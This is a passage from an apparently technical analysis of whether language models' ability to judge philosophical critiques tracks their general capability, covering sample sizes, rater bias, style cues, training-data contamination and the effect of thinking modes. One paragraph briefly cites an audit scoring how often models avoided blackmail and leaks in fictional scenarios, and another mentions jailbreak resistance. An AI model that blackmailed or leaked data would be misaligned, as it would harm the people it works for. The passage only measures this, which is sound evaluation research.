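Flagships are also a biased sample. A company chooses its flagship partly by general benchmarks, so a model that judges arguments unusually well but does only moderately well on other tests is left out of the chart. Similar selection affects benchmark data in general. Epoch AI says its correlations come from relatively few observations, which are subject to selection biases. Some of its benchmark pairs have as few as five models in common.

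A better sample for a new test is the 17 models from nine developers in Epoch AI's table that came out between 8 July and 13 August 2026. Their ECIs range from 145.2 to 161.6, while the trend in the ECI record rises by only about 1.4 points over those five weeks. LMCA scores for all 17 would show whether the 2025 result still holds for current models, with very little confounding from release dates.

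### Small samples

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation is Fisher's method. It converts the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and converts both ends back. For a correlation of 0.90 among nine models, z is 1.47 and the margin is 0.80, which gives an interval of 0.59 to 0.98. To halve the margin, a study would need 27 models. The method is designed for ordinary correlations, so for rank correlations the interval should be slightly wider still.

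This interval is also valid only if the nine models are an independent random sample of the models the claim is about. But six come from OpenAI, and o3-pro is a version of o3 that does more computation before answering, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. We can't estimate how much larger from these data alone.

Correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when they are based on few models. In an audit of safety benchmarks, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four tests of AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations. Across seven models, two of the tests had a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested a conflict between them, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive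 or negative.

### What the audit found about judging

One of the four tests, R-Judge, measures judgement rather than action. The model reads a record of what an AI agent did and decides whether the record is unsafe. As in judging arguments, the model evaluates a text somebody else produced, but R-Judge has a simple answer key that labels 301 of its 571 records unsafe and 270 benign.

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines two quantities. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model detects. Precision is the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean:

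F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers "unsafe" for every record has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could distinguish unsafe records from benign ones to some extent.

Two of the audited models show how this affects a ranking. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 97% of the benign records safe and had an F1 of 0.702. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B labeled only 4% safe, so it answered "unsafe" almost every time, yet its other published results also imply an F1 of about 0.70.

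Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at specificity, the share of benign records that a model clears, and at balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and recall. They compared each measure with two tests of general knowledge, a 500-question sample of MMLU and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The rank correlations are for 20 models:

| R-Judge measure | Always answering "unsafe" | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
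|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.690 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The same verdicts from the same models track general capability closely or hardly at all, depending on the measure. Specificity alone depends as much on how readily a model calls something unsafe as on how well it judges. GPT-4.1 nano cleared 79% of the benign records and the full GPT-4.1 only 61%, which makes the small model look like the better judge. But the small model detected only about 39% of the unsafe records, while the full model detected about 91%. Balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake, is much higher for the full model (0.76 against 0.59).

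Balanced accuracy is thus the fairest of the four measures of judgement here, and its correlation of 0.71 with MMLU is similar to that between two ordinary benchmarks. This agrees with the LMCA result that more capable models tend to judge better. F1 correlates even more strongly with MMLU, but it is a poor basis for any conclusion because it scores a constant answer above five working judges. LMCA's public score doesn't have this weakness, since a judge that gave every critique the same rating would get no credit.

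Specificity is also the audit's clearest example of how a small sample can mislead. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.85 on the first nine models the researchers tested, but 0.16 on all 20. The later figure is well outside Fisher's interval for the first nine, which runs from 0.43 to 0.97, because those nine were not a random sample of the 20. Anyone who had stopped at nine models would have concluded, with apparently decent statistical support, that clearing benign records depended mostly on general capability.

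The LMCA comparison also began with nine models and a similar correlation, 0.90, but its correlation stayed high when more models were added, at 0.85 with 33.

Wang and colleagues ran each model in the audit only once per benchmark and planned each stage after seeing earlier results, so they describe all of their analyses as exploratory. The audit is also limited by its use of MMLU and GPQA, which mainly measure knowledge and are much narrower measures of capability than the ECI.

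### Models from the same developer

Models from one company usually share training data, training methods and the people who decide what counts as a good answer. Companies also often train small models on the output of their larger ones. If something in Anthropic's training explains why all eight Claude models rank higher on LMCA than on the ECI, counting them as eight independent pieces of evidence exaggerates what they show.

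By a rough formula from survey research, the data are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent models, where n is the number of models, m is the average number per developer, and c is the correlation between the departures of models from the same developer. The 33 models come from five developers, so m is 6.6. If c were 0.3, which is only a guess, the 33 models would count as about 12, and Fisher's interval around 0.85 would widen from about 0.72–0.92 to about 0.55–0.96.

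No single developer's models produce the correlation between LMCA and the ECI. Across all 33 models, the rank correlation stays between 0.84 and 0.86 when any one developer is left out. Across the 18 models from April to August 2025, it stays between 0.75 and 0.86. The 0.75 comes from leaving out OpenAI, which removes 11 of the 18 models. Similarly, R-Judge's correlation between balanced accuracy and MMLU stays between 0.66 and 0.82 when Wang and colleagues leave out each organisation in turn.

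This check can't show how other companies' models would behave. The 33 models include none from xAI, DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba.

Resampling by developer gives an interval for the correlation that allows for the clustering. The researcher randomly draws whole developers rather than individual models, with repeats allowed, includes all of a developer's models each time it is drawn, and recalculates the correlation. This is repeated many times. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) resampled model families this way in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which covered 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks.

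After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between refusing or failing harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. If the 19 models were independent, the confidence interval would be about 0.38 to 0.89. Resampling by organisation widens it to 0.17 to 0.97.

The LMCA comparison has too few developers to resample. It has only five, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, supply 23 of the 33 models. About one resample in 13 would contain neither of these two, and Microsoft, one of the other three, has a single model. An interval from such resamples would depend heavily on a few unusual ones.

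Calculating a separate correlation for each company avoids confounding by differences between companies, but leaves even fewer models in each correlation. In a larger set of 40 models, Wang and colleagues compared general knowledge with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was 0.59 among eight OpenAI models and 0.71 among five from Anthropic, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. These could be real differences between companies or just noise, and the correlation across all 40 models, −0.16, is not close to any of the four. On LMCA, the correlations do not conflict in this way, since all three companies with at least six models have correlations of 0.87 or more.

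The strictest comparison is between successive models of the same family and tier, such as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, because it cancels out whatever the two have in common, including most of the company's habits. Newer models are nearly always both more capable and better at judging arguments, so a rise in both scores is not enough to show that one tracks the other. A better test is whether larger gains in capability came with larger gains in judgement.

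In 14 such steps in the LMCA ranking, both models have an ECI. The rank correlation between the rise in ECI and the fall in ranking error is 0.63, with a rough interval of 0.14 to 0.87. The two largest falls in error were from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 (0.049, with a gain of 16.5 ECI points) and from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 (0.047, with a gain of 12.5). At the other extreme, the error rose by 0.008 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite a gain of 7.5 points.

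Time could still confound this comparison, because some steps took longer than others. Controlling for the length of the step lowers the correlation only slightly, to 0.58. But among the seven steps that took almost the same time, between 115 and 134 days, the correlation is about zero. OpenAI's step from o1 to o3 reduced the error by 0.028, compared with 0.021 for the step from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5 nano, with less than half the gain in ECI.

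Seven steps from one model to its successor are too few to show that the link disappears. Each step is the difference between two noisy errors, and some steps share a model, so one lucky score can make one step look large and the next look small. Still, these steps are the weakest part of the case for a close link. General capability predicts judgement well across models of one period, but it predicts much less reliably how much judgement will improve from one model to the next.

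## Confounds inside the judgement test

Comparing models released in the same week removes the effect of time, but the judgement score can still be misleading. A model can gain points on LMCA by identifying who wrote a critique, sharing the main rater's habits, or running with a high token limit. Such advantages inflate the correlation with general capability if they go mostly to more capable models, and lower it if they go to weaker models or to models at random.

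### Style cues

Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves, in a recognisable style, are almost always strong. They suspect that a model could score well on the dataset in a meaningless way by picking up on these differences.

A simple calculation shows how much such a shortcut might raise a judge's score. Suppose that half the critiques are model-written, that experts rate these 0.15 on average and the others 0.50, and that all the ratings together have a standard deviation of 0.35. A judge that gave every human-written critique one rating and every model-written critique a lower one would have a correlation with the experts of half the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, or 0.175/0.35 = 0.5, and so would score 50 on LMCA without assessing any of the arguments. The group averages are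 invented, but about half the critiques in the 2025 dataset were model-written.

The basic prompt contains no rated examples, so the shortcut works only for a model that already rates machine-sounding prose lower. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen 3.6-27B seemed to do the opposite. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that it gave a rating of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or below, but to only 10% of the equally bad human-written ones. That is about 17 critiques out of 58 against 4 out of 42, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

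Style probably lowers the score of a model like this. A newer model that marked down machine-written prose would do better on LMCA even if it followed the arguments no better. If more capable models tend to mark prose down in this way, this would strengthen the correlation between LMCA scores and the ECI.

The human ratings may contain a similar bias. Raters did not see where a critique came from, but they could often tell that a language model had written it. Someone who has read hundreds of weak model-written critiques might give the next one less benefit of the doubt. Cooper and colleagues mention that such critiques sometimes seem to make a correct point by accident and then go on to show no understanding of it, which makes it hard to decide how much credit they deserve.

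The most direct check is to score models on critiques from one source at a time. Dhoot and colleagues did half of this when they tested their risk-averse models on 763 human-written critiques of 287 positions. Running the models from the 2025 ranking on the same critiques would show whether the ranking depends on telling machine prose from human prose. The long critiques by the dataset's creators would still stand out, so the critiques compared should also be similar in length.

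Another check is a baseline that predicts a critique's rating from only its length and authorship. Its score should appear next to the models' scores. The partial correlation can then remove the baseline's contribution, leaving zero for a model whose score came entirely from those two cues. If a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.70 with the experts' and 0.50 with the baseline's, and the baseline's have a correlation of 0.50 with the experts', the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.60.

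A third option is to rewrite the critiques. Qwen's ratings of rewritten critiques stayed very close to its ratings of the originals, even before fine-tuning. Its ratings of Mandarin translations were also broadly similar, though noisier. This is evidence that the ratings don't depend on particular wording. It is weaker evidence that they don't depend on fluency or confidence, because a fluent critique usually stays fluent when reworded.

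### One rater's standards

Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, so LMCA mostly measures agreement with one person. Her slips and changes of mood have little effect on how models rank, because they lower every model's score by a similar amount. Her usual standards are a bigger concern, because some models may match them more closely than others.

One position in the dataset claims that selecting for a deaf child in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. On these views, the selection does not wrong the deaf child, who would not otherwise have existed. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. The raters sometimes disagreed about how far to discount a critique for objections that neither the position nor the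 critique mentions. A model that knows the objections to person-affecting views might discount this critique more than the main rater did, and its greater knowledge would then lower its score.

Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge that their intuitions influenced their ratings of critiques that rest on a thought experiment, and that such intuitions often correlate with a person's philosophical conclusions. A model that shares the rater's conclusions could therefore look like a better judge. This could favour Anthropic's models, because Cooper and colleagues (2026) built the Conceptual Reasoning Index with Anthropic, where two of the six authors work. All eight Claude models rank higher on LMCA than on the ECI. Shared standards for what makes a good argument are one possible explanation, but nobody has tested it.

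Scoring the same models against another expert would test this. Caspar Oesterheld's ratings are the best candidate because there are about 200 of them. On those critiques, the 95% interval for GPT-5's custom weighted loss is ±0.018, twice as wide as on the full dataset. That is narrow enough to confirm the broad order, since GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano are 0.222 apart, but too wide to distinguish GPT-5 from Claude Opus 4.1, since those two are only 0.011 apart.

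### Critiques that model judges helped to choose

Choosing critiques that the team's best model judges disagreed about puts those judges at a disadvantage. If two judges each correctly classify critiques as good or bad 80% of the time, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so each is right on only half of the chosen critiques. A third judge that is also right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will still be right on 80% of them.

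The team's best judges presumably ran on some of the most capable models of the time. The selection would therefore have lowered the scores of strong models in 2025 and made the correlation with the ECI look weaker than it was. It would also exaggerate later progress, because a new model can score higher just by making different mistakes. The exaggeration is smaller if new models repeat their predecessors' mistakes.

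The team also included some critiques because the judges had rated them highly. This again lowers the judges' scores where those ratings were wrong, but raises them where the ratings were right, so the net effect depends on the proportion of ratings that were wrong.

If the dataset recorded why each critique was included and which judges were involved, anyone with access could rank the models again without the critiques that models had helped to choose. The difference between the two rankings would show how much this selection affects the ranking.

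### Rechecking ratings against models

Emery Cooper rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges. This can favour those judges even if they don't influence her and all her changes are correct.

Suppose that she has misjudged ten critiques, and that each verdict is simply "good" or "bad". Judge M is right about seven of the ten, and she rechecks those seven because M disagrees with her. She corrects them all. The other three mistakes remain, because M makes them too. Judge N is also right about seven of the ten, but only five of these are among the seven that M got right:

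| Judge | Actually right | Counted as right before the recheck | Counted as right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, used for the recheck | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| N, not used | 7 | 3 | 6 |

The recheck made the ratings much better, but two equally good judges now seem to differ widely. Because the strongest models were used for the recheck, this bias would favour models with a high ECI and strengthen the correlation between ECI and judgement scores.

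People who label the answer key might be swayed by a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, some of them with a language model's suggestions on screen. Those with suggestions followed them often enough to shift the mix of labels towards the model's. When the researchers used the assisted workers' answers as the answer key, models' F1 scores on some labels were up to 0.56 higher than with unassisted workers' answers.

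An effect that large is very unlikely in LMCA, because Emery Cooper is an expert and gives her own rating before she looks at the models' ratings. But her impression that the models' ratings helped little is only moderately reassuring, because the crowdworkers didn't notice a problem either and reported more confidence with suggestions than without.

LMCA is unusually well suited to a check because it keeps the original ratings. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* reports that some critiques have several ratings by the same person, who occasionally re-rated them because of a large disagreement with a model. One could score every model against both the first and the revised ratings. Better ratings should improve the scores of all good judges. For example, on the critiques that several experts rated, GPT-5's loss was 0.206 against Emery Cooper's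 first ratings and 0.169 against the experts' final average. If the rechecks favoured the models used in them, those models would improve more than other models that had done equally well on the first ratings.

### Prompts, cut-off answers and refusals

The wording of the prompt can favour some models. The 2025 ranking used a simple prompt, but the team has also worked extensively on prompts that bring models' ratings closer to the experts'. A prompt improved by studying one model's mistakes will probably suit that model and its relatives best. BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, a leaderboard site, claims that small choices in prompts and other settings can change a model's accuracy by up to 70% and reverse rankings. That is weak evidence about LMCA, because the claim is about benchmarks in general and the site offers a remedy for the problem. It would be better to write several prompts in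 advance, run every model on all of them, and measure how much the correlation with the ECI varies.

The public leaderboard runs every model at its maximum effort, which can also make the comparison unequal. Each company decides what its highest setting allows, so one model may reason for far longer than another. Since the ECI also uses each model's best setting, a higher limit can raise both scores and strengthen the correlation. Comparing models at the same number of output tokens would remove this effect.

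Dhoot and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens. This was enough for almost all responses from Google's Gemma models, but most responses from Qwen3.8-27B ran out of tokens before the model had given its ratings. The researchers reran Qwen with 4,096 tokens on a smaller set of 324 critiques, but left those results out of their main table because they were not comparable.

When averaging a model's loss, they also excluded any response without seven valid ratings. Excluding failures can make a model look better than it is, because long deliberation is more likely on hard critiques. For example, a model with a loss of 0.20 on easy critiques and 0.40 on hard ones has a true average of 0.30 if there are equal numbers of each. If it finishes all the easy ones but only a quarter of the hard ones, its average over finished responses is 0.24.

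On their two tests of general knowledge, Dhoot and colleagues counted an unreadable answer as wrong. A model that often broke the required format would therefore lose points for capability but not for judgement. Across many models, this difference in scoring would weaken the correlation for reasons unrelated to reasoning. A better analysis would report how often each model gave unreadable answers, treat them the same way on both sides, and compare models on the critiques that all of them completed.

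Refusals raise a similar issue. GPT-4 refused to fully answer 18% of the items in ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so its score is based on the rest. Claude Fable 5's score includes Opus 5's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused, which pulls the two models' scores together. This substitution may hide part of the gap between them, but it cannot explain why Fable 5 scored lower, because the difference has to come from questions Fable 5 answered itself. Scoring both models only on the questions neither refused would show how much of the gap is hidden.

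### Texts that models have already read

Of the 442 positions in the 2025 dataset, 276 come from books, magazines, blogs or forums. Many of these texts, and published replies to them, are probably in models' training data. A model might then rate a critique highly because it recognises a well-known objection, without working out whether the objection succeeds. Larger models tend to remember more of their training data, so this would inflate the correlation between judgement scores and capability.

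Remembering a text helps much less here than on a test with an answer key, because the model has to rate a particular critique, and many of the critiques were written for the dataset by language models or the team. The expert ratings are harder to find than the texts. Epoch AI notes that the dataset is not public, although the 2025 paper prints a few rated examples, including the one about Aunt Dahlia. An early release offered about 500 of more than 1,000 rated critiques to approved researchers. If some of those had leaked into training data, newer models would do better on the shared critiques than on those the team withheld, after adjusting for difficulty. The 276 published positions could be compared in a similar way with the 68 that are hand-written or come from coursework, most of which are probably not online.

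Changing the questions is a stricter test. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions in which "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option and became the right choice. A model that has only memorised which answer goes with which question will fail. LMCA allows an equivalent change, such as restricting a defence of utilitarianism to finite cases and then having the model rate the objection from infinite welfare again. A model that follows the argument should rate the objection much lower, while one that only recognises a famous objection will not. No such results have been published for LMCA, so the size of the effect is unknown.

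### Models' preference for model-written text

A model may also overrate critiques that it wrote itself or that resemble its own writing. Most of the weak critiques in LMCA are model-written, so a judge with this preference would make mistakes on the critiques that experts rate lowest. Qwen's high ratings for bad model-written critiques fit this explanation, but the way the team selected critiques could also explain them. In the study of debate speeches, strong models rated machine-made speeches more harshly than people did, especially those by GPT-2, so models do not favour all machine writing. This comparison is limited, though, because GPT-2 writes much worse than current models.

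A model may overrate its own critiques partly because they are convincing to every judge, so measuring its preference for its own writing requires a comparison with another judge. Suppose model A overrates its own critiques by 0.25 and other models' critiques by 0.15, while another judge overrates A's critiques by 0.20 and the other models' by 0.14. The difference is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for the other judge, so only about 0.04 is A's preference for its own work. This calculation needs a record of which model wrote each critique. If the models that wrote the most critiques are also the strongest, a preference for their own writing would lower their scores and weaken the correlation with the ECI.

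### Correcting for noise

Random error in either score also weakens a correlation. It makes the models' scores vary more, but if the errors in the two scores are independent, it does not make the scores vary together. The correction that raised 0.85 to about 0.91 for the 33 models allowed only for noise in LMCA. With noise in both scores, it becomes

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

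where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. A score's reliability is the share of its variance between models that is not random error. If the observed correlation is 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.80/√0.855, or about 0.87.

LMCA's ceiling of about 85 comes from noise in the experts' ratings of individual critiques and is not a measure of the test's reliability. The noise lowers all models' scores by roughly the same factor, so their order and relative spacing stay almost unchanged. For example, three models whose ratings had correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with the true quality of the critiques would score about 77, 60 and 43. Treating the 72% of rating variance that reflects true quality as LMCA's reliability would raise the observed correlation from 0.80 to 0.97 and wrongly suggest that the two abilities are almost identical.

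The reliability of LMCA scores across models depends on how widely the scores vary. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points and the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10, the reliability is 1 − 1.5²/10², or 0.98. Among a few leading models with a standard deviation of 2, it is only 0.44. Even if the ECI had no error, a true correlation of 0.80 within that group would appear as about 0.53. This reduction is in addition to the effect of a narrower range of capability.

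Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the positions into two random halves and scoring every model on each. If the two sets of scores correlate at r, the reliability of the full test is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.82 between halves gives 0.90. Splitting by position keeps all critiques of the same text in the same half.

This method detects only random error. Style cues and the main rater's standards affect both halves in the same way, so they raise the estimated reliability as if they were part of the ability being measured. Correcting for noise is also misleading when the two scores share errors, as they might if LMCA results go into the ECI.

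### Scores near chance and near the ceiling

Very weak judges all score about the same on LMCA, however much they differ in general capability. In the 2025 ranking, 14 of the 42 models have a 95% interval that reaches 0.173, the error of random ratings. GPT-5 nano is one of them, so its surprisingly low rank may be partly luck.

Such bunching has little effect on a rank correlation across the whole list. If the order of those 14 models were random and the other 28 matched the ECI perfectly, rho would still average about 0.96 overall, but zero within the group of 14. The overall figure can therefore be high even when the test cannot rank a third of the models.

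Ordinary correlations are more sensitive. Suppose five models have ECIs of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160, and score 0, 0, 0, 30 and 60 on a judgement test. The correlation is 0.88. Adding two models with ECIs of 100 and 110 that also score 0, which is chance level, lowers it to 0.78, although nothing has changed among the stronger models. Bunching at both ends can instead raise the correlation. If three models with ECIs of 120, 125 and 130 all score 0, and three with ECIs of 155, 160 and 165 all score 85, the correlation is 0.97, even though the test can't distinguish between the models within either group.

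The top scores on DTBench, the decision theory test, are already close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI, random guessing gives 40% on its capability questions, so Claude Fable 5's score of 98% is 58 of the 60 possible points above chance. With 407 questions, the standard error of that score is about 0.7 points, so the order of two models that score 97% and 98% is mostly luck.

LMCA has more room left below its ceiling, and Cooper and colleagues planned in 2025 to add harder arguments and more second ratings to keep that ceiling above the best models. If they select the harder arguments because current models get them wrong, the new items will again put those models at a disadvantage. Until the new items are added, the simplest precaution is to calculate the correlation separately for models that score both clearly above chance and clearly below the ceiling, and to report how many models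 that leaves.

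## Changes that move one score without the other

Any two models differ in many ways. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1, was trained differently and reasons at length before answering, so its better judgement could come from any of these. Changing one thing about a single model and measuring both scores before and after avoids most of this problem, because the developer, release date and pretraining stay the same.

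Such experiments can also separate abilities that normally improve together. Judgement and general capability might rise together only because companies improve many things from one generation of models to the next. If so, some changes to a model should raise one score without changing the other.

### Ten models with and without thinking

The change with the most data is thinking. Cooper and colleagues compared the weighted pairwise ranking error, where lower is better, for ten pairs of models:

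| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 | −0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 | +0.014 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 | +0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 | −0.011 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 | +0.007 |
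| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 | −0.004 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 | −0.015 |

The thinking version did better in six of the ten pairs, worse in three and equally well in one. Its error was lower by about 0.001 on average, while the 95% interval for each single error is about ±0.02. If the pairs are independent, the interval for the average change is narrower, running from an improvement of 0.007 to a worsening of 0.005.

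There is also no sign that thinking helps some models and harms others. If each error had independent noise with a standard error of 0.01, noise alone would give the changes a standard deviation of about 0.014, which is more than the observed 0.009.

For the Claude and Gemini pairs, Cooper and colleagues switched a setting on the same model, and the average change across these six pairs is exactly zero. The Qwen and Mistral pairs are less controlled comparisons because the models in each pair were trained separately. The largest improvement, 0.015, is between a Mistral Small from March 2025 and a Magistral Small from June 2025, so it could partly reflect three more months of development.

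Even the versions without thinking reasoned step by step, because the basic prompt instructs every model to do so. The comparison therefore shows what trained thinking adds to ordinary written reasoning.

### How much thinking should have helped

Cooper and colleagues say reasoning models have made rapid progress in mathematics and coding, but they don't give mathematics or coding scores for the ten pairs. Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of how reasoning has affected general capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

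At that rate, reasoning models would have gained about 7 ECI points on the others by August 2025. In the 2025 ranking, the error fell by about 0.003 for each ECI point between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5. If thinking improved judgement as much as other sources of capability do, those 7 points should have lowered the error by about 0.02. Even the favourable end of the interval for the ten pairs is a reduction of 0.007, which corresponds to only 2 or 3 ECI points.

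The 7-point estimate probably overstates the effect of thinking alone. Companies have built thinking into their newest and best models, so part of the gap between the two trends comes from other improvements. Still, the LMCA result would be surprising even if thinking accounted for only half of the gap.

The result may also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better at judging arguments than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, despite having a higher ECI. Only 3.7 Sonnet has a thinking mode, and if much of its gain in ECI came from thinking, we would expect little improvement on LMCA.

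### Why thinking made so little difference

Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies train models' thinking mainly on problems with easily checked answers, and that the skill carries over poorly to conceptual questions. They doubt that judging arguments is too quick a task to benefit from longer reasoning, because they believe longer reasoning can improve scores on LMCA.

More recent evidence from another kind of task fits this guess. Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite an early 2026 report by METR, which measures time horizons. The report found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify and they could try many approaches. Both results come from the same agents, but they don't show that thinking caused the difference.

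Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o3-pro lead the LMCA table, but this doesn't show that thinking improves judgement. Five of the ten best judges ran without thinking, including Claude Opus 4.1 in third place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no thinking mode and still did better than o1. GPT-5 and o3 are also among the most capable models in the table for reasons other than thinking, such as newer training data, so we would expect them to rank high even if thinking added nothing to their judgement.

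The ten pairs include no OpenAI models, though, so thinking might help OpenAI's models more. The closest thing to a test is comparing o3 with o3-pro, which does more computation. o3-pro had a lower ranking error, but the intervals overlap widely, and the two models' custom weighted losses are almost equal (0.234 against 0.236).

Alternatively, the models may have thought for longer without considering the decisive issue. Someone who misreads a position may not notice the mistake by working out its consequences in more detail. Examining the models' reasoning could help distinguish this from Cooper and colleagues' explanation. If the models usually found the decisive issue but reasoned badly about it, poor transfer from mathematics would be the more likely cause. If they never reached it, a prompt directing them to it might be enough to fix the problem.

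### Newer models

The Conceptual Reasoning Index can't be used to repeat the comparison for 2026, because it runs every model at its maximum effort. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* has the closest substitute, a comparison of the ratings a model gives immediately with those it gives after written reasoning. Reasoning lowered the error by about 8% for Qwen 3.6-27B (from 0.108 to 0.100) and 23% for Claude Opus 4.8 (from 0.065 to 0.050). Both figures probably exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, since only the ratings with reasoning are averages of three responses.

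Most of the difference between the two models is present without reasoning: Opus 4.8 leads by 0.043 when both answer immediately and by 0.050 when both reason first. Its advantage as a judge seems to come mainly from what it has learned before it starts to reason about a particular critique. This fits the 2025 result, in which the choice of model mattered far more than whether it was thinking.

The 2025 comparison can no longer be repeated exactly for some of the leading models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, and their lowest available setting is "low", according to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, its software for testing models. Researchers could compare low with maximum effort instead, but they would also need to record how much the model actually reasoned. GPT-5.6 models, for example, treat the effort setting as an upper limit and may not reason at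 all about prompts they classify as easy. If they classify rating a critique as easy, raising the limit might have no effect.

### Rated examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting means including a few worked examples in the prompt, here critiques with their expert ratings. It doesn't change the model, so any improvement in judgement comes without a change in general capability.

Cooper and colleagues found that few-shot prompting can make models reason much more thoroughly about critiques. This prevented some, but not all, mistakes of the kind Claude Opus 4 made about Aunt Dahlia. They don't compare scores with and without examples, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, the finding suggests that the basic prompt leaves some of a model's ability unused. If the unused part varied between models, a ranking based on the basic prompt would partly measure how readily each model starts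 to reason carefully.

Rated examples can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. They show the model that most critiques get low ratings, which lowers its custom weighted loss but not its ranking error. Examples about the position being judged reveal more, because they may show how the experts read an ambiguous sentence in it. When LMCA uses one model to grade another's new critique, the grader sees rated critiques of the same position, so its fairly accurate grades don't show how well it would judge a position that had no ratings.

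A better test would measure each model's ranking error under three prompts: one with no examples, one with rated examples from other positions, and one that only asks for longer reasoning. If asking for longer reasoning helped as much as the examples did, the benefit would come from reasoning more carefully. If only the examples helped, it would come from learning the experts' standards.

### Fine-tuning that affected judgement alone

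The best evidence on training comes from a study by Dhoot and colleagues, who used LMCA to check for side effects. They wanted models to be averse to gambling with resources, so they wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained models to behave like that character. One copy of the model, the teacher, had the description in its prompt. Another copy, the student, answered everyday questions about decisions without seeing the description, and training moved its word choices closer to the teacher's.

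They trained students on twelve versions of the risk-averse character. They also trained three controls for each model, including one on a character unrelated to risk, the curator of a small-town mineral collection. For Google's Gemma models, they then measured the custom weighted loss on 747 LMCA critiques, along with accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA:

| Model | LMCA loss | MMLU-Redux | GPQA |
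|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, original | 0.355 | 81.0% | 28.0% |
| Risk-averse (average of 12) | 0.349 | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Mineral curator | 0.378 | 81.9% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, original | 0.318 | 91.0% | 50.5% |
| Risk-averse (average of 12) | 0.314 | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| Mineral curator | 0.347 | 90.0% | 52.0% |

Training on the risk-averse characters had a large effect on behaviour but little effect on judgement. The best student of the 31-billion-parameter model chose the option that suited its character in 91% of the main tests, up from 14% for the original. All 24 risk-averse students had an LMCA loss within the original model's 95% interval.

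The curator character had the opposite effect. It made both models worse at judging arguments, by 0.023 and 0.029, while their scores on the general tests stayed about the same or rose. Both times, the loss was outside the original model's interval and higher than any risk-averse student's. After training, the larger model judged arguments almost as poorly as the original smaller one (0.347 against 0.355), but still scored 9 percentage points higher on MMLU-Redux.

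This is the clearest case so far of one score moving without the other, but it may not be a loss of judgement. The general tests required a single letter and allowed at most 32 tokens, whereas LMCA required step-by-step reasoning and seven ratings. The larger curator model wrote much less during training than the risk-averse students, 17 million tokens compared with at least 24 million. If it also reasoned more briefly about critiques, its ratings could have got worse in a way that a one-letter test would not detect. A mathematics test with written solutions would show whether the damage was limited to judging arguments.

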